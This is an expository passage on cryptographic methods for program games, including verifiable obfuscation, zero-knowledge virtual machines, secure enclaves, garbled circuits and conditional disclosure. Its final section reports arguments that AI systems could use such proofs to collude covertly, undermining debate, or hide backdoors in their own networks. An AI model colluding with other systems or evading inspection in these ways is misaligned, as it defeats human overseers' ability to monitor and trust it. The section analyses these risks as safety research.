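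A more general method is to hide a computer-checked formal proof. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have formalised proof-based program games in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and have an automated method for proving that pairs of programs cooperate. In principle, Ann could run a proof checker on her secret program and a secret proof about it, then prove in zero knowledge that the checker accepted the proof. Bob's program could rely on this instead of searching for a proof itself, and cooperate with a program it can't read.

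### Obfuscated code with a checkable promise

Bob can't run a program if he has only a commitment to it. If Ann sends him an obfuscated program, he can run it but can't inspect it. *Secure and trusted white-box verification* (2016) notes that one kind of obfuscation rules out any check that depends on reading the program. Verifiable obfuscation, which Saikrishna Badrinarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets Bob check a property chosen in advance. Ann obfuscates her program and proves in zero knowledge that the result came from some program with that property.

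*A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (Bartusek, Jawale and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of this for use in proofs about quantum states. The obfuscator takes a program and a public test φ, and anyone can check the obfuscated program against φ. If the check succeeds, then except with negligible probability the obfuscated program behaves exactly like some program that passes φ, and someone who had set up the public parameters with a hidden trapdoor could extract that program from it. The obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs must still be hard to tell apart.

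Their obfuscator uses an idealised hash function that hides keys behind short labels called handles. A zero-knowledge proof can't easily cover the handles, because people can only check them by querying that function. The construction therefore checks them by sampling:

1. Ann generates many sets of keys, commits to each set and publishes its handles.
2. A hash of everything she has published selects about half of the sets, and she has to open them. Anyone can check that their keys match their handles.
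3. She obfuscates her program once with each unopened set, and proves in zero knowledge that all these copies come from one program that passes φ.
4. Bob runs all the copies and takes the most common answer.

Ann would need many bad sets to change the answer, and each one escapes inspection with probability ½. If she needed 100, all would escape with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. The security proof relies on the idealised hash function, and the underlying obfuscator is no more practical than those described earlier.

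Verifiable obfuscation would stop Ann from hiding an instruction that makes her program defect when it receives a secret token. A test φ could require that the program match a public template in which Ann fills in only certain numbers. But φ has to run quickly, so it can't test whether a program never defects unless Ann also supplies a formal proof for it to check.

Bob can run a verified program as often as he likes, so he can still find the seller's lowest price with seven queries. If he receives only a commitment and a proof, he has no program to run, so he can't find the price this way.

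### Proving which program made the move

All these proofs are about a program that Ann has, but she might play the game with a different one. Nisan Stiennon raised this objection in comments on a post discussed below. He imagines an AI that writes DUPOC, shows it to its opponent as its own source code, and defects after the opponent cooperates.

In a program game, the referee runs the submitted programs, so the referee could check that Ann's program matches her commitment. Without a referee who sees the code, Ann can attach to her move a proof that her committed program produced it. Zero-knowledge virtual machines generate such proofs for ordinary software. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe how they work in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*:

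1. The machine runs the program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate value in a table.
2. It expresses the rules for each instruction as equations. After an addition, for example, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs.
3. It produces a short proof that the table satisfies all the equations.
4. The other party checks the proof without seeing the table or running the program.

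Checking takes milliseconds even if the program ran for hours, although producing the proof takes far longer than running the program.

A missing equation can let a dishonest prover forge a proof. In one system, the machine stored a 12-bit number as two bytes, so it represented −1 as 255 + 15 × 256 = 4,095. The second byte should never exceed 15, but no equation enforced this. A dishonest prover could enter 31, and the machine would compute with 8,191 and still produce a valid proof. Wen and colleagues built a tool that looks for such gaps and found 14 previously unknown bugs in six widely used systems, all since fixed. The recipient of a forged proof can't tell that it is forged, so a player relying on such a system also relies on its equations being complete.

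Secure enclaves are the hardware alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. An enclave is a part of a processor that shields a program from the computer's owner and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Enclaves are much faster, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and design. Researchers have broken into enclaves, as in the 2018 Foreshadow attack on Intel's chips.

### Letting the programs meet in an encrypted computation

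The players can also let each program read the other in full without either owner seeing the other's code. Secure multiparty computation allows several people to compute a joint result from private inputs while learning only the result. Andrew Yao's method for two people, from the 1980s, would work like this in a program game:

1. Ann and Bob agree on a circuit that takes both programs as input, runs each on the other's text for a fixed number of steps, and outputs the two moves.
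2. For every wire in the circuit, Ann picks two random labels, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1.
3. For every gate, she encrypts the correct output label under each combination of input labels, and sends Bob the encrypted entries in random order.
4. She sends the labels for the bits of her own program. Bob gets the labels for his through a protocol called oblivious transfer, which gives him one label of each pair without telling Ann which.
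5. Bob works through the circuit. At each gate he can decrypt exactly one entry, and the label he finds there looks random to him. At the end, Ann tells him which output labels mean which moves, and he tells her the result.

With standard optimisations, each AND gate takes 32 bytes of communication and XOR gates take none. The 31-gate program whose obfuscated version took up nearly 12 gigabytes would need about a kilobyte, plus the labels for its inputs. Comparing two 10-kilobyte programs, as CliqueBot does, would take about 2.6 megabytes. Running a secret program takes more communication because the circuit has to hide which gates the program contains. Leslie Valiant showed how to build a circuit that can run any program of *n* gates using a number of gates proportional to *n* log *n*. For a million-gate program, that is a small multiple of 20 million. These figures assume that both players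 follow the instructions, and protection against cheating would increase them.

The assumptions are also weaker than those for iO. Two players need oblivious transfer, which cryptographers can build from learning with errors or from Diffie–Hellman assumptions, without sub-exponential hardness. Players with private channels need no hardness assumption if a large enough majority of them is honest. Barak and colleagues' impossibility theorem isn't an obstacle, because no player holds a reusable copy of another's program to run on itself.

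In exchange, both players have to take part in every game. Anyone can run an obfuscated program at any time, but Ann's encrypted circuit works only once. That limit helps a seller with a secret price, because a buyer gets only one answer, while an obfuscated program would have answered all seven questions.

The result can still reveal a lot. Suppose a seller's limit is 62, a buyer's limit is 90, and their programs agree on the halfway price, 76. The seller can then work out that the buyer's limit was 2 × 76 − 62 = 90. Ann could also submit a program that cooperates only if a particular bit of Bob's code is 1, and learn that bit from her own program's move.

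The players also have to carry out the moves their programs choose. Otherwise Ann could see that both programs chose to cooperate, and then defect. A referee or a contract could enforce the result, but the player who learns it first may quit the protocol before the other learns it. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that no two-player protocol can in general guarantee that either both players get the result or neither does.

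How much early stopping matters depends on the agreement. Suppose stopping early counts as mutual defection and Ann sees the moves first. If two copies of CliqueBot are about to cooperate, stopping would lower her payoff from 2 to 0. But under the lopsided agreement described earlier, she always cooperates and Bob cooperates 60% of the time. She could stop whenever Bob's program was about to defect, which would raise her average payoff from 0.8 to 1.2 and lower Bob's from 2.4 to 1.2. To discourage this, each player could put down a deposit that they lose if they stop early.

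### Disclosing only to those who disclose

Sometimes a player would reveal her secret if she could be sure how the other would use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 1 proposes how to divide a territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 starts a war that harms both. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. Without that knowledge, country 1 wouldn't risk an attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So a strong country 2 refuses inspection, and war follows.

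In this model, each player learns her private information and then submits a device that reads the others' devices. The device determines the player's move and who learns her information. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't lie. Country 2 can therefore submit a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to a fair division and no attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that give each player, whatever her private information, at least what she could expect if the others shared their information with each other, hid it from her, and punished her.

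Earlier work by Françoise Forges let players make commitments but not disclose their private information. An agreement then also had to leave no player wanting to misrepresent her information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had shown that this requirement can make efficient bargaining impossible between a buyer and a seller who each have a secret price limit. With conditional disclosure, they can reach an efficient deal. Revealing her limit doesn't hurt the seller in that sale, because the buyer's device has already fixed how the price depends on it, but the buyer might use what he learned in a later sale.

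The devices in the proof recognise each other by identity, like CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program that extends GroundedFairBot and responds to how other programs behave. All copies see the same random numbers, one for each level of simulation, but no copy has access to its own level, so none can behave differently in trial runs.

When the program decides whether to disclose, it follows these rules:

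1. With a small probability ε, disclose to everyone.
2. Otherwise, run the other programs to see whether they disclose and what they do. If all of them disclose and play their part in the agreement, disclose to everyone.
3. If not, disclose only to players who disclose in return and are either punishing the deviator or, according to the shared random numbers, about to cooperate outright.

When the program chooses a move, it first checks whether everyone else discloses, and punishes if anyone doesn't. If everyone does, it cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates only if the others cooperate too. When the next level is about to cooperate outright, it instead runs shortened versions of the others' disclosure programs, which stop if they try to run anything else. This ensures that the programs finish.

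Copies of the program always reach the agreed outcome. A player who submits a different program can gain at most *u*[1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *u* = 3 and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.06. The equilibrium is only approximate because a deviator occasionally benefits from outright cooperation.

A player who shows her source code may reveal private information before any rule about disclosure takes effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only the moves and the permitted disclosures. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. They mention secure multiparty computation as one possible way to build the box.

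### Whether AI systems could use these tools to collude

In *Proof of Collusion*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that such tools could let future AI systems cooperate far more widely than people expect, and that this might be very bad. He presents it as a collection of unfinished ideas. The argument goes as follows:

1. Two AI systems negotiate an agreement.
2. Each analyses its own neural network and produces a formal proof that it will keep the agreement.
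3. Each converts its proof, which is probably enormous, into a form that the other can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits.
4. Zero-knowledge proofs or computation on encrypted data hide everything else about the two systems.

Gietelink Oldenziel worries that AI systems could prove to each other that they will collude, even if their designs and goals differ. This would undermine debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's reasoning for human judges. Debate assumes that systems trained towards opposing goals won't collude, but they could do so while still appearing to argue.

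Stiennon objects that an AI could produce proofs about a cooperative program and then act in some other way. He thinks an AI could prove that it is running the program in the proofs by combining secure enclaves, checks on the computer's startup software, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs. Two systems would probably struggle to arrange all of this without the hardware's owners noticing.

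A second difficulty, which Gietelink Oldenziel raises himself, is that an AI could build a backdoor into its own network that no feasible inspection would find. He suggests that the other system could try to remove any backdoor by retraining the network while its inner workings stay encrypted, but he doesn't show that this would work.

One commenter doubts that the scenario will arrive in time to matter. He expects formal verification of neural networks to be extremely hard, and thinks that if it became practical, people could use it to make AI systems much safer. Measured running times support his expectation about difficulty, since a method that takes two hours for 4,000 states is far from proving how a network with billions of parameters will behave. His claim about safety is less certain, because AI systems might learn to verify each other before people use the same methods to make them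 safer.

AI systems might not need to verify their networks if they can hand a decision to a small program. A payment or a vote could depend on a few lines of code in an enclave, and proving facts about code that short is already feasible. Debate is harder to hand over because the network itself writes the arguments. A short program could transfer a reward to a debater who left out an objection, but it would need a way to detect the omission.
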